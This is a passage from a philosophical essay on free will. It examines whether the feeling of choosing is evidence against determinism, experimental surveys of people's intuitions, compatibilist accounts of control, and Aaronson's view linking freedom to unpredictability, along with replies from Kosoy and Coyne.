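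O'Connor therefore prefers to justify the belief in free will another way. People who investigate nature assume from the start that it has a regular causal order. He suggests that people dealing with each other have a similar built-in assumption that they and others are free, and that they are entitled to it without argument. If so, the belief could be reasonable even if the feeling of freedom were worthless as evidence. But a natural assumption can be false, and this argument gives someone who already doubts free will little reason to change their mind.

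### Causes that nobody notices

In the seventeenth century Spinoza suggested that people think they are free only because they are aware of their actions and unaware of what causes them. This doesn't fully explain why people believe in free will. Capes suspects that many people would lose that belief, or hold it less firmly, if they lost the feeling of freedom but remained just as ignorant of the causes. People don't know what causes their hiccups either, and nobody thinks they hiccup freely. Spinoza's remark is more useful as a warning, like Laplace's, against mistaking ignorance of causes for knowledge that there were none.

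Hume and Mill, often mentioned alongside Spinoza, made different objections. Hume accepted that people experience being able to go either way, but called the experience false. Mill denied that they have it. Suppose I decide not to commit a murder and later reflect that I could have done it. According to Mill, I am imagining a slightly different past, in which I wanted to kill more than I dreaded killing. If that is all I mean, my belief that I could have done it is compatible with determinism. Hume and Mill can't both be right about the experience, and which of them is right is partly a question for psychologists.

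The modern version of Spinoza's objection is more serious. In *The phenomenology of agency and deterministic agent causation*, Pereboom describes libertarian freedom as having several options available in a sense that rules out causal determination by factors beyond one's control. In an earlier paper, which Capes quotes, he argued that our experience would be the same if hidden causes determined our decisions and we were ignorant of enough of them. Carl Hempel had made a similar point in 1958 with the example of a timid man who feels completely free when he stands up and makes a speech, although he does it because a hypnotist has told him to.

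Keith Lehrer replied to Hempel that evidence can be good even though it might mislead, since otherwise nobody could trust what they see. Capes adds that a man who knows he is at a hypnotist's show has a particular reason to distrust his feeling of freedom, while most of us have no such reason. These replies address the mere possibility that the feeling is mistaken. But Pereboom claims that we would have the same feeling whether or not our choices were determined. If so, the feeling can't raise the odds that a choice was undetermined.

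### Martians and painted mules

Van Inwagen, though a libertarian, also thinks that introspection can't reveal free will. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) he imagines that Martians implant a tiny device in every baby's brain. The device contains instructions for the person's whole life and causes each of the person's decisions to match them. Nobody can feel it working. Van Inwagen argues that if people could find out by introspection that they have free will, they could also find out that way that they have no Martian device, which they obviously can't.

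According to Capes, the philosopher Jean-Baptiste Guillon replies that van Inwagen's argument closely resembles familiar sceptical arguments about perception. A sceptic could say that if I could learn by looking that there is a table in front of me, I could also learn by looking that I am not dreaming about one. Most philosophers believe they can learn about tables by looking, so they think something is wrong with the sceptic's argument, though they disagree about what. Guillon thinks whatever answers the sceptic will also answer van Inwagen.

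Guillon also finds the objection hard to square with van Inwagen's own reason for believing in free will. Van Inwagen is confident that people are morally responsible for some of what they do, and thinks they could not be without free will. But it would be just as surprising if anyone could rule out Martian devices by thinking about morality.

Van Inwagen argues against the claim that people can find out by introspection that they are free. Capes claims only that the feeling is some evidence of freedom, and he considers a similar objection to that claim. If the feeling supported free will, it would also support the conclusion that people have no Martian devices, and it doesn't. He replies that the same reasoning would wrongly discount the experience of acting as evidence that people act. Suppose the devices move people's bodies directly, so that their beliefs and intentions have no effect.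 Nobody with such a device ever really does anything. Capes's experience of typing a sentence doesn't reveal that he has no such device, yet it is surely part of his reason for believing that he is typing.

He argues that the objection wrongly assumes that evidence for a claim must also be evidence for everything that follows from it. Fred Dretske gave the standard counterexample. If an animal looks like a zebra, that is evidence that it is a zebra, and if it is a zebra, it isn't a mule with painted stripes. But the animal's appearance is no evidence that it isn't a painted mule, because a painted mule would look the same.

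A numerical example shows how much this reply achieves. Before looking into a pen, a visitor thinks there is a 60% chance that it holds a zebra, a 10% chance that it holds a painted mule and a 30% chance that it holds a giraffe. She then sees stripes, which rule out the giraffe and raise the chance of a zebra to about 86% and of a painted mule to about 14%. She now has better reason to believe that the animal is a zebra, but only because she has eliminated the giraffe. The zebra is still six times as likely as the mule, as it was before she looked.

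Ted's feeling of control is good evidence that his leg didn't just twitch, because twitches feel different. But if Pereboom is right, it is no evidence about whether earlier events determined his decision. Sight has a similar limit, since it can't show people that they aren't dreaming, but they can still trust their eyes because they think dreaming is very unlikely. The libertarian can't dismiss determinism in the same way, because physicists have not ruled it out, and Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is deterministic. For all the libertarian knows, determinism is as likely to be true as false.

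Capes answers that he knows of no compelling evidence that our behaviour is determined. That leaves libertarianism unrefuted, but it doesn't make the feeling of freedom evidence that our choices are undetermined. Compatibilists have better grounds for trusting the feeling, because they count Ted as free if he acts on his own reasons and nobody is manipulating him, and they can reasonably regard manipulation as rare.

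### Whether an experience can represent a choice as undetermined

A libertarian might object that we experience our choices as undetermined, so if they were determined, the experience would be misleading. Some philosophers find this claim hard to understand. Tim Bayne thinks people can't experience whether determinism is true, just as they can't tell by looking at the Taj Mahal when it was completed.

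O'Connor agrees that few people have the concept of determinism in mind when they choose. He thinks they have a vaguer experience of being able to settle what their motives leave open, and that nobody could have this power unless their choices were undetermined. A child can see a triangle without knowing that its angles must add up to 180 degrees. Ted's experience could likewise require indeterminism without containing any thought about it. O'Connor finds this plausible but admits that it is hard to establish.

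In *Freedom and the Phenomenology of Agency*, Nida-Rümelin (2017) thinks that microphysical determination is incompatible with being active at all, and that philosophers are wrong to locate the conflict in free action specifically. Someone who jiggles her legs during a lecture, without any plan or attention, experiences herself as moving them. Similarly, a squirrel running up a tree looks to us as though it is doing the running itself. Nida-Rümelin holds that seeing the squirrel this way excludes seeing its running as determined by earlier events, including events in its brain. She argues that these experiences are largely accurate, and therefore that earlier events do not determine what people and squirrels do.

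Yet Nida-Rümelin allows that a person may have no alternative. Someone whose values and convictions leave only one acceptable course may be unable to do anything else, but still actively take that course in light of her reasons. Nida-Rümelin offers this as a compromise in which libertarians are right that action excludes microphysical determination, and compatibilists are right that a free person needn't have been able to act differently.

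The argument depends on her description of the experience, which she adopts as a working assumption and defends elsewhere. If the description is correct, watching a squirrel gives us evidence about whether microphysical events determine what animals do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from watching an animal, and it would be safer to look for a more modest description.

In *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, Horgan and Timmons (2022) distinguish an experience that represents something as lacking a feature from one that doesn't represent whether it has the feature. A photograph of the front of a house, for example, doesn't show whether the house has a back door. Similarly, Ted may experience his getting up neither as determined nor as undetermined.

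Horgan and Timmons explain why people confuse the two. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first make the second move. Ted doesn't experience his own action as something that unfolds without him, and he experiences it as unlike a billiard-ball collision. But many causal processes are unlike billiard-ball collisions, including digestion and the firing of the nerves that move his legs, and he doesn't experience those as causal processes either. So he can be right that his action isn't like a collision without knowing whether it has determining causes of some other kind.

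They conclude that introspection alone can't show that the experience represents choices as undetermined. They had raised similar problems in 2011, when *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will* asked whether combining introspection with other kinds of evidence might help. In their 2022 work, they argue that the best explanation of the evidence is that the experience doesn't represent choices as either determined or undetermined. A hiker benefits from sensing the difference between moving her own legs and a boulder rolling towards her, since she can control only her legs. They see no further advantage in her feeling that her leg movements are undetermined. They also challenge readers to imagine two experiences of acting, one that doesn't represent whether the choice has determining causes and one that represents it as having none, and to say how the two would differ, which they think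 nobody can do.

Horgan and Timmons make a stronger case against relying on introspection than for their view that the experience of freedom leaves open whether our actions are determined. Their case for that view draws on guesses about what would have been useful to our ancestors, which are hard to test. And if nobody can distinguish an experience that leaves the question open from one that presents action as undetermined, a libertarian can say that the first kind is impossible, because free action is by nature undetermined and the experience reflects this. Horgan and Timmons admit that this reply takes away much of the force of their argument from experience, but they think compatibilism wins on other grounds.

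### How planning could make a choice feel open

If the experience doesn't represent choices as undetermined, why do so many thoughtful people believe it does? Deery, in work he describes with Nahmias, looks for the answer in how people plan. People deciding what to do simulate what would happen if they took each option. For example, Ted imagines that if he gets up, he will have a beer but may miss the start of the game, and that if he stays, he will see the start but remain thirsty.

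To compare these futures, Ted has to treat his choice as a variable that he can set to either value. He ignores whatever normally fixes that value because he only wants to find out what would follow from each choice. Scientists do much the same when they set a dial by hand to see what it affects. So while Ted plans, in his model of the world, his choice has effects but no causes.

Suppose someone asks Ted to think of his choice as the outcome of everything that has happened since 1900. In this larger model, the choice can take only one value. Ted feels that the two models conflict, so he judges that determinism would make his experience false. Deery thinks this is a mistake because the models describe the same choice for different purposes. The philosopher Jenann Ismael compares them to views of a building from close up and from far away.

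This explanation is speculative, but it strengthens Pereboom's objection considerably. A planner whose decisions were all determined would still need to compare options and leave the causes of its own choice out of the comparison. If Deery is right about where the feeling of freedom comes from, we should expect that feeling as much in a deterministic world as in an indeterministic one.

Deery also uses David Chalmers's account of colour to answer people who remain sure that they experience their choices as undetermined. A ripe apple looks as if a simple red quality covers its surface, though science gives good reason to think that nothing has such a quality. We still distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one. Chalmers says that the experience is *perfectly* accurate only if the apple has the simple quality, but *imperfectly* accurate if it has whatever property normally causes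 things to look red. Deery suggests that the feeling of freedom could likewise be imperfectly accurate, even if determinism is true, as long as the person has whatever capacities normally underlie the feeling.

This would mean the experience is not a complete illusion. But someone who wants to know whether she could really have taken the other option will not be satisfied to hear that her feeling has its usual cause.

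### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers tend to assume that everyone experiences choosing as they do. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspected that philosophers' theories were influencing their reports of this experience, so they asked 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined making a tough decision and then thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise", and picked the statement that best described what they had in mind. Sixty-two per cent said they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Thirty-five per cent said they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3% chose neither.

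Nahmias and colleagues also asked twelve people to talk aloud while they chose between three apartments. The participants said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", and none of them mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice. This is weak evidence, since people who are thinking about floors may not comment on what choosing is like. Better evidence is hard to get, as an older study shows. In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published reports from six trained observers, including herself, who repeatedly chose which of two liquids to drink. At first they tended to describe the process passively, as if one of the drinks were drawing them towards it. After Wells's procedure directed their attention to something they had seemed to miss in the choice, they began to report an experience of "Self-activity". They may have discovered something that was there all along or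 learned to see what the theory predicted.

Wells's observers also felt less in control when the drinks were about equally appealing. In a later survey by Malcolm Westcott, people rated choosing between two important and apparently equal options as the least free of seven kinds of situation. People seem to feel freest when they know what they want, which fits poorly with van Inwagen's view that people act freely only when they find no obvious answer.

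Deery, Bedke and Nichols thought the 2004 survey had asked the wrong question. It told students to think "I could have chosen otherwise" whether or not the decision had felt that way. It also asked about hard decisions, and people may say they couldn't have chosen differently just to express commitment, as Martin Luther supposedly did when he refused to renounce his writings. The students also may not have understood what "exactly the same" was meant to include.

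In their own online studies, the researchers first gave participants a simple choice and asked whether it felt as if they could take either option. Almost all said it did, and only those participants continued. The researchers then explained determinism, which they called "causal completeness". If it is true, and we could replay the past up to the moment when Barack Obama picked Joe Biden as his running mate, including everything in Obama's mind, he would pick Biden again. The researchers checked that participants understood this and removed the roughly 6% who kept answering the questions wrong.

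The others rated their agreement with a statement from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). In the sledding study, the statement was that if determinism is true, something is mistaken about how the decision felt, or about the claim that they could have gone the other way. In the studies of donations and buttons, the statement was that if determinism is true, they couldn't really have chosen differently. As a check, one group instead rated a statement about ignorance, which was that if determinism is true, they had known all along which of two buttons would earn them five cents.

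| Situation | Number of people | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a sled ride, about to steer left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagining a sled ride that took place years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagining a donation to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Making a real donation to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Making a real donation to trees or to children with cancer | 40 | 5.85 |
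| Choosing between two buttons | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button pays (ignorance check) | 38 | 2.66 |

Every average except the last is above the midpoint of 4 by more than chance would easily explain. People tended to think that determinism conflicts with the openness they felt, but not with their ignorance of what would happen. This counts against the suggestion that people who say "I can do either" mean only that they don't yet know what they will do.

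It is less clear that the ratings describe an experience. During the training, participants learned that under determinism Obama's decision "had to happen". Someone who remembers this will naturally agree, without consulting any feeling, that nobody could have chosen differently. Only the version about an upcoming sled ride asked directly how a decision felt. It had 27 participants and produced the lowest of the six averages on openness. Deery and colleagues point out that the sledding questions were worded differently and still produced results in the same direction. They also say they aren't inclined to treat the experience as evidence of undetermined choice.

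The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to. The 2004 survey was about what people mean by a thought about the past, while participants in the 2013 studies compared a feeling with a theory they had just learned. A woman who turned down a job might say that "I could have taken it" means she would have taken it for a higher salary. She might also say that on the day it felt as if she could choose either way, and that this feeling would be mistaken if the distant past had fixed her decision. In 2023 Deery and Nahmias, one from each team, jointly described the evidence as extremely limited and mixed.

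Some people may have no settled view for a survey to measure. On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, a collaborator of Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis reports that a fair number of participants in one of their studies agreed that a person would do something no matter what. These participants also agreed that there was a slight chance the person could have chosen not to, even with the same past and laws of nature.

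Larger surveys with better wording could show how people judge their experience, but could not easily show whether those judgments are right. Horgan accepts that people often judge that determinism would make their experience false, and admits he is tempted to do so himself. He thinks merely raising the question of determinism makes people apply a stricter standard of freedom than they normally use. If so, a researcher who explains determinism before asking about the experience may produce the answer she is trying to measure.

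### If the experience is silent on determinism

Suppose Horgan and Timmons are right that Ted doesn't experience his choice as either determined or undetermined. Then his experience gives him no evidence against determinism, and a libertarian must rely on something else, such as the consequence argument. But proving determinism would not show that Ted's experience was an illusion. Deery and Nahmias point out that if people do experience their choices as undetermined, and the choices are determined, then people are under an illusion for most of their waking lives.

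A machine that forecast everything Ted did would not prove his experience false either. He felt that getting up was his own doing and that he could have stayed, but he need not have felt that his choice was unpredictable. So nobody can show that predictable people aren't free just by appealing to how choosing feels.

Even if the feeling of freedom doesn't show whether determinism is true, it could still support the claim that people have free will. Capes compares it with seeing an apple. Nobody can see an apple's genes, and something without the right genes isn't an apple, yet seeing an apple on the table is a good reason to believe it is there. But the comparison is weaker if free will requires indeterminism, because we have plenty of evidence that things that look like apples have apple genes, and no similar evidence that decisions that feel free are undetermined.

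Some compatibilists argue that freedom can't depend on whether determinism is true, because we already have good reason to believe that we are free but have to wait for physicists to tell us about determinism. O'Connor considers the reply that compatibilists face a similar risk from psychology, since they think that people's conscious purposes guide what they do, and psychologists might discover otherwise. He doesn't think psychologists could consistently discover this about people in general, because they trust an experiment only if they believe that the experimenters acted on the purposes they report. A finding that conscious purposes never guide action would therefore undermine the experiments behind it. He accepts that people are often wrong about their motives in particular cases.

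## Views on which neither prediction nor feeling decides the matter

Many compatibilists think free will depends on whether a person controls what she does, not on whether her actions can be predicted or whether she feels able to act otherwise. Suppose Ruth finds a wallet in the street with £200 in it. Anyone who knows her could forecast that she will return it, because she always does and because she thinks the money belongs to its owner. Aaronson would ask whether a machine could forecast everything Ruth does. A libertarian who trusts introspection would ask whether it felt to her as if she could keep the money. These compatibilists would ask whether Ruth controls what she does.

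### Acting on one's own reasons

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this control, on which a person's will is free if she can have the will she wants. His account relies on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates his craving and wishes he acted on a different desire, while the other is glad of his craving. Ruth wants to return the wallet and, unlike the first addict, is content to be the kind of person who has that desire.

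This account doesn't require Ruth's desires to be sensible, so other compatibilists, such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, look at how people respond to reasons. Suppose a violent man asks Ruth for his ex-wife's wallet, which has her new address inside. Ruth sees a strong reason to refuse, and does. A man with a compulsion to return lost property would hand it over, although he and Ruth act the same way with ordinary wallets. Someone who decides by tossing a coin would ignore the reasons in both cases.

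A forecaster could predict Ruth and the compulsive man equally well, and would do worst with the coin-tosser, who doesn't respond to reasons at all. So predictability is a poor guide to this kind of control. A perfect predictor could help a compatibilist by predicting Ruth's response to every situation she might meet, including the one with the violent ex-husband, which would show whether she responds to good reasons. The predictions might not show whether somebody had secretly engineered her to respond that way.

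Being predictable can be a mark of good character. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett wrote that nobody could induce him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars. His friends could safely bet on that, and he didn't think this made him less free. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* points out that lasting preferences and character traits should make some choices partly predictable from brain activity. An earlier Scientific American piece, on Aaronson's prediction game, proposes a "Toddler Test". Toddlers predictably answer "no" to any question, but they do so precisely to exercise their will.

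Aaronson can accept all of this, because he doesn't claim that every successful forecast makes a person less free. A friend who is sure what Ruth will do with the wallet may have no idea what she will name her dog. The honest person is a counterexample only to the cruder view that freedom means being hard to predict. To reject Aaronson's criterion, a compatibilist has to say that Ruth would still be free if a machine could forecast everything she does.

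Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done anything else. In a version of his example, a neuroscientist has hidden a device in Ruth's brain. If she were about to decide to keep a wallet she has found, the device would make her decide to return it. She decides for her own reasons to return it, so the device does nothing. She couldn't have decided to keep the wallet, but she seems to deserve just as much credit as she would without the device.

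The example depends on prediction, because the device has to detect what Ruth is about to decide. Libertarians object that if some earlier sign in her brain guarantees her decision, the decision is determined and she is not responsible for it. If the sign does not guarantee her decision, they argue, she might still have decided to keep the wallet before the device could act. The example is therefore most persuasive to people who already think a perfectly predictable decision can be free.

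### Open choices in a deterministic world

The philosopher Christian List defends the idea that people have real alternatives. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, published on The Brains Blog, he argues that we should believe in free will for the same reason physicists believe in fields and forces. In his view, our best explanations of human behaviour depend on treating people as agents who have alternatives and whose choices control their actions, and we can't do without those explanations.

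List reconciles this with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose Ted's brain might be in either of two microscopic states as he sits on the sofa. Under deterministic laws, one leads to his getting up and the other to his staying. But both amount to the same state of mind, in which he is thirsty, keen on football and undecided. A physicist who knows the microscopic state sees only one possible future, while a psychologist who describes Ted completely in psychological terms sees two. List thinks the psychologist's description is the right one for questions about agents.

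If so, a machine that read Ted's microscopic state and forecast his choice would not show that he lacked alternatives. Critics will say that he never had them, because his brain was in only one of the two states, and from that state he was always going to get up. *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, a thesis on List's theory, argues that List, despite his efforts, is left with the traditional compatibilist idea of a hypothetical possibility. On that reading, "Ted could have stayed" means only that he would have stayed if something had been different. List's theory explains why psychologists may treat choices as open, but someone worried by the consequence argument will want to know what was open to Ted given the actual state of his brain.

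### Weak and strong compatibilism

Aaronson is more sympathetic to compatibilism than his criterion might suggest. He calls someone a weak compatibilist if they think a person can have free will in a universe governed by impersonal mathematical laws. A strong compatibilist thinks a person can have free will even if somebody builds a machine that predicts all of that person's future choices, or the exact probabilities of those choices, and the person can check the predictions afterwards. Aaronson's view is compatible with the weak form but not the strong one.

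His reason is partly that a perfect predictor would leave nothing about Alice's choices for us to discover, and partly that it would amount to a second Alice. He says he would be troubled if such a machine existed, but he takes seriously the possibility that it can't exist, perhaps because chaotic processes in the brain magnify microscopic details that nobody can measure.

Aaronson's view makes Alice's freedom depend on whether physics allows an instrument that could read the crucial details of her brain, which may seem irrelevant. She could weigh the same considerations in the same way in two law-governed worlds, only the first of which allows such an instrument. Aaronson would call her free only in the second, even if nobody in the first ever builds the instrument. He can reply that people in the first world could be copied, which would raise hard questions about who they are. But a strong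 compatibilist will say that those questions are about identity, and that Alice has just as much control in both worlds.

Nahmias, in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, describes someone who must choose between two job offers by 5:00 pm. Suppose a scanner forecasts at noon that she will take offer A, because it detects how much she cares about living near her sister. If she had cared more about the salary, she would have taken offer B, and the scanner would have forecast that. The forecast depends on her reasons and plays no part in her choice. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, use this reasoning to explain why people might call a perfectly predicted voter free.

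The philosopher Walter Glannon takes the opposite view. Why Evolution Is True's *Free will* (2011) quotes him as saying that if the brain activity now known only to correlate with decisions turned out to cause them, this would threaten free will "on any definition by any philosopher". That is too strong, because if the brain activity is the woman's weighing of the two jobs, a compatibilist would hope that it causes her decision. But if the activity determined her decision regardless of what she thought about the jobs, most compatibilists would agree that she wasn't free.

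Nahmias and Thompson argue that people could be free even if a brain scanner predicted their every choice. They doubt that anyone could build one, since it would have to measure enormously complex activity and calculate the result before the brain produced it. They have a good answer to the fear that prediction would take control away from the person, but it doesn't address the consequence argument, which would apply whether or not anyone made a prediction.

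### Kosoy's argument from reasons

In 2024 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, argued that unpredictability would be bad for an agent. She was responding to Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, in which he linked what is special about humans to the possibility that nobody can copy, predict or rewind their minds. Kosoy argued that people decide by using their knowledge to find the plan that best serves their goals. They compute this decision from their memories and desires, so a person who acts for reasons is largely predictable. Someone who instead drew on arbitrary quantum information left over from the early universe would not, she wrote, be "an agent or a mind in any meaningful sense".

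Aaronson replied that Kosoy had overlooked choices that are neither dictated by reasons nor capricious, since people often have good reasons for two or more options. He compared this to ChatGPT's selection of a next word when two candidates each have a probability above 30%. In his view, nobody could have identified the relevant dispositions beforehand, even if an observer might argue afterwards that they made the person's choice inevitable. He suggested that the act of deciding might even create those dispositions.

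This is a good answer to the charge that unpredictable people must be irrational. If the woman with two job offers has strong reasons for each, she will act on good reasons whichever she takes. But ChatGPT is an awkward comparison for Aaronson. Its program calculates the probability of each possible next word and then uses a random-number generator to pick one. Anyone with access to the program could know the odds exactly, and on Aaronson's view randomness with known odds isn't freedom. The woman's choice would therefore be free only if something with no knowable odds settled it. He would still have to explain why this gives her more control than a coin toss would.

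Another commenter pointed out that being unpredictable is often useful, because other people can exploit what they can anticipate. If a footballer always aims penalties to the left, goalkeepers will soon learn to dive that way. But the footballer can prevent this by choosing sides at random with fixed odds, so the advantage of surprising a rival doesn't require Knightian freedom.

Kosoy's argument also has a gap, because a decision computed from memories and desires is predictable only to someone who can find out what they are and carry out the computation. Aaronson wants to know whether anyone could do this to a living person. Kosoy also asked why Aaronson should still treat unpredictability as necessary for what is special about humans if much of human choice is algorithmic. Aaronson could reply that the remaining choices are the ones that matter for freedom. Van Inwagen would agree, since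 he thinks people act freely only when they find no obvious answer. But Ruth's honesty suggests that we also value the control people have when the answer is obvious.

Kosoy added a thought experiment, asking whether anyone would conclude that women aren't people if men's brains contained some unclonable quantum ingredient and women's brains didn't. Aaronson said he would change his speculations if empirical findings undermined them. But Kosoy's point is that we recognise people by how they behave, and would go on doing so whatever physicists found. This argument is convincing about personhood but less so about freedom, because people do change their minds about how free someone is when they learn that the person has a brain tumour or was hypnotised.

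### Coyne's objection that only determinism counts

The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks Aaronson changed the subject when he said in a television interview that he doesn't care about determinism unless it can be "cashed out into actual predictability". In *A computer scientist finds the question of free will uninteresting* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne argues that a forecaster would have to model a person's brain and everything in the universe that affects it, which is impossible, at least in our time. But he thinks nobody really chooses what to do, whether or not anyone can forecast it, because people are made of molecules that obey the laws of physics.

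Coyne's practical point doesn't count against Aaronson's criterion, because the criterion concerns what physics allows, and the predictor may receive a record of whatever reaches the brain. Coyne thinks a predicting machine is possible in principle because physical processes produce all behaviour. Aaronson rejects this inference, since a physical process can follow exact laws and still depend on details that no instrument could read.

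Coyne cares about determinism because he thinks it has consequences that don't depend on prediction. He argues that if criminals have no choice about their crimes, courts should care less about retribution and more about protecting the public, reforming offenders and deterring others. Aaronson's essay quotes a poem by Ambrose Bierce in which a philosopher objects that hanging is unjust because there is no free will. The officers reply, "We hang because we must," which excuses the court on the same grounds as the criminal.

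Bierce's joke doesn't refute Coyne. Coyne wants to change what judges do, and he needn't blame them for what they have done. A good argument can still move a judge whose every thought is determined. But Coyne is then relying on judges to respond to reasons, and many compatibilists use "free will" to mean the ability to do that. He is happy to let them use the words that way. He and the compatibilists may still disagree about whether a criminal who could respond to reasons, and didn't, deserves to suffer for it.

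In *Eddy Nahmias* (2012), an earlier post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne complains that compatibilists define free will too broadly. By their definition, he argues, a computer that gives different outputs for different inputs would have free will, because it appears to make choices. He grants that a brain is more complex and conscious, but doubts that this makes us any freer. Compatibilists can answer that most computers don't weigh reasons or care about anything. If somebody built one that did, compatibilists should be prepared to call it free.

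In *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, Doyle (2022) argues that Coyne is looking for freedom at the wrong scale. An apple is red even though none of its carbon atoms is, and likewise a person may be free even if the molecules they are made of are not. Doyle is right that unfree molecules don't imply an unfree person, but the consequence argument doesn't rely on that inference, because it starts from the past state of the whole world.

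### How far the hidden-variables reply succeeds

Aaronson emailed Coyne a short answer, which Coyne added to his 2019 post. He argued that anyone can make a theory deterministic by adding hidden variables, as Bohm did for quantum mechanics. In his view, the question of whether the world is deterministic is therefore only about one description of it, while the question of whether somebody could predict a person without destroying them is about the world itself.

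A radioactive atom shows how cheaply anyone can add hidden variables. Suppose that every atom comes into existence with a hidden number *u*, picked at random between 0 and 1, and that the atom decays at the time

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*u*),

where *T* is its half-life. An atom with *u* = 0.25 decays after exactly two half-lives. The atom lasts longer than a time *s* whenever *u* is less than one half raised to the power *s*/*T*, and the probability of that is also one half raised to the power *s*/*T*, just as in the standard theory. The atom's future is now completely fixed. Yet if nobody can measure *u* except by waiting for the decay, no experiment could distinguish this theory from one in which the decay is pure chance.

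Determinism becomes testable when combined with a further claim, such as that nothing done to one particle can instantly affect a distant one. In one test, described as a game, two players who can't communicate each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and reply with a bit. They win if their replies match, except that when both receive a 1, their replies must differ. If they can only agree on their replies in advance, they win at most 75% of the time. If they share entangled particles, whose measured properties are linked as quantum mechanics describes, they can win about 85% of the time. Since the 1980s, experiments have confirmed with increasing certainty that nature violates limits of this kind. Unless the particles' properties are correlated with the experimenters' choices of what to measure, this rules out local hidden variables. It doesn't rule out Bohm's deterministic theory, in which a measurement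 can instantly affect a distant particle.

Aaronson's reply is effective against the evidence Coyne offers. Coyne admits he can't prove determinism, but supports it by saying that the laws of physics never seem to be violated. Laws that give only probabilities are never violated either, so this is no evidence that the laws are deterministic.

The reply works less well as a reason to dismiss determinism altogether. An atom that carries a hidden number is different from one that doesn't, even if nobody can tell them apart. Aaronson has shown that determinism is a bad research question, but even a question that is hopeless to investigate can have an answer that matters to people who fear that they don't control their own actions.

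Coyne doesn't need determinism either. He writes that quantum events may affect behaviour but "do not violate physical determinism", which is false if determinism means that the past and the laws fix everything. He seems to mean that physical causes, sometimes including chance, produce everything people do. That claim doesn't depend on hidden variables, and Aaronson accepts that the laws of nature are impersonal and mechanical. They disagree about whether a wholly physical person could be free by being unpredictable, which the email doesn't address.

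### Whether other people think prediction removes freedom

Coyne also claims that surveys show most people think of free will as a power to have done otherwise that is independent of physical causation. If he is right, most people should think that a perfect brain scanner would rule out free will. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) tested this prediction in three experiments. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reports that they had 223, 185 and 180 participants, all American undergraduates.

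In the first experiment, some students read about future scanners that perfectly predict a person's every decision from earlier brain activity. Others read about scientists who could also manipulate the person's decisions. Most students still attributed free will and responsibility to the person when the scientists could only predict, but not when they could manipulate. The results were similar in a second experiment, which emphasised that the mind depends entirely on the brain, and in a third, in which mindreaders made the predictions and the story suggested that mind and brain are separate. The researchers concluded that most people don't see perfect prediction as a threat to free will unless it also makes them worry about manipulation.

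Nahmias and Thompson report figures from a separate study that used much the same story. A woman named Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists predict everything she decides before she is aware of it, including her vote for Green in the governor's race. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. Of the 122 students whose answers the researchers analysed, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if this technology existed. Most (80%) thought such technology was possible.

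Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists could alter Jill's decisions without her knowledge. About 80% said she lacked free will when the scientists altered a decision. Even for a decision the scientists left alone, only 74% said she acted of her own free will, so the mere possibility of interference seems to have bothered some people. Those who thought the technology would make Jill's reasons irrelevant were also more likely to deny that she was free or responsible. Nahmias and Thompson conclude that people object to causes that bypass a person's reasons, and mostly don't see prediction as such a cause.

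Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that participants in the 2014 experiment hadn't really accepted its story. They gave the same text to online participants and analysed 102 people's answers. Among those who read that the scientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said her choice was free. But 69% of these people said that she could have voted for somebody else after the predictive brain activity, and 84% that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. Rose and colleagues argue that people read undetermined choices into a story that excludes them, so their answers don't show that they think free will is compatible with perfect prediction.

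A compatibilist could object that saying Jill "could have voted for somebody else" may just mean that she would have if she had wanted to. In a later experiment, Rose and colleagues therefore asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to press a button with the other hand. Participants who read that the scientists only predicted her choice gave an average rating of 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, participants imagined recreating the universe just before Jill's decision and estimated the chance that she would use the other hand. Sixty-nine per cent gave a figure other than 0% or 100%, though 48% also did so when the scientists manipulated her.

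Yet one of Rose and colleagues' own experiments gives Nahmias some support. When Jill was only choosing which hand to press a button with, 97% of those who read the prediction story said she chose freely, but only 24% said she could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred. About three quarters apparently accepted that the brain activity had settled which hand she would use, and still called her free. However, 62% said she could have changed her mind once she was aware of her decision, so many of the participants gave inconsistent answers.

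In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues tested two older stories on 1,296 participants and found the same problem. In one story, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at 6:00 pm on January 26th, 2195. In the original study, 76% of participants said that he robbed it of his own free will. In the new study, 93% could correctly say what the story stipulated, but many of those who called Jeremy free and responsible also gave answers that conflicted with the story. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that people's answers largely supported incompatibilism when researchers drew their attention to the difference between being able to do otherwise in a deterministic world and in an indeterministic one.

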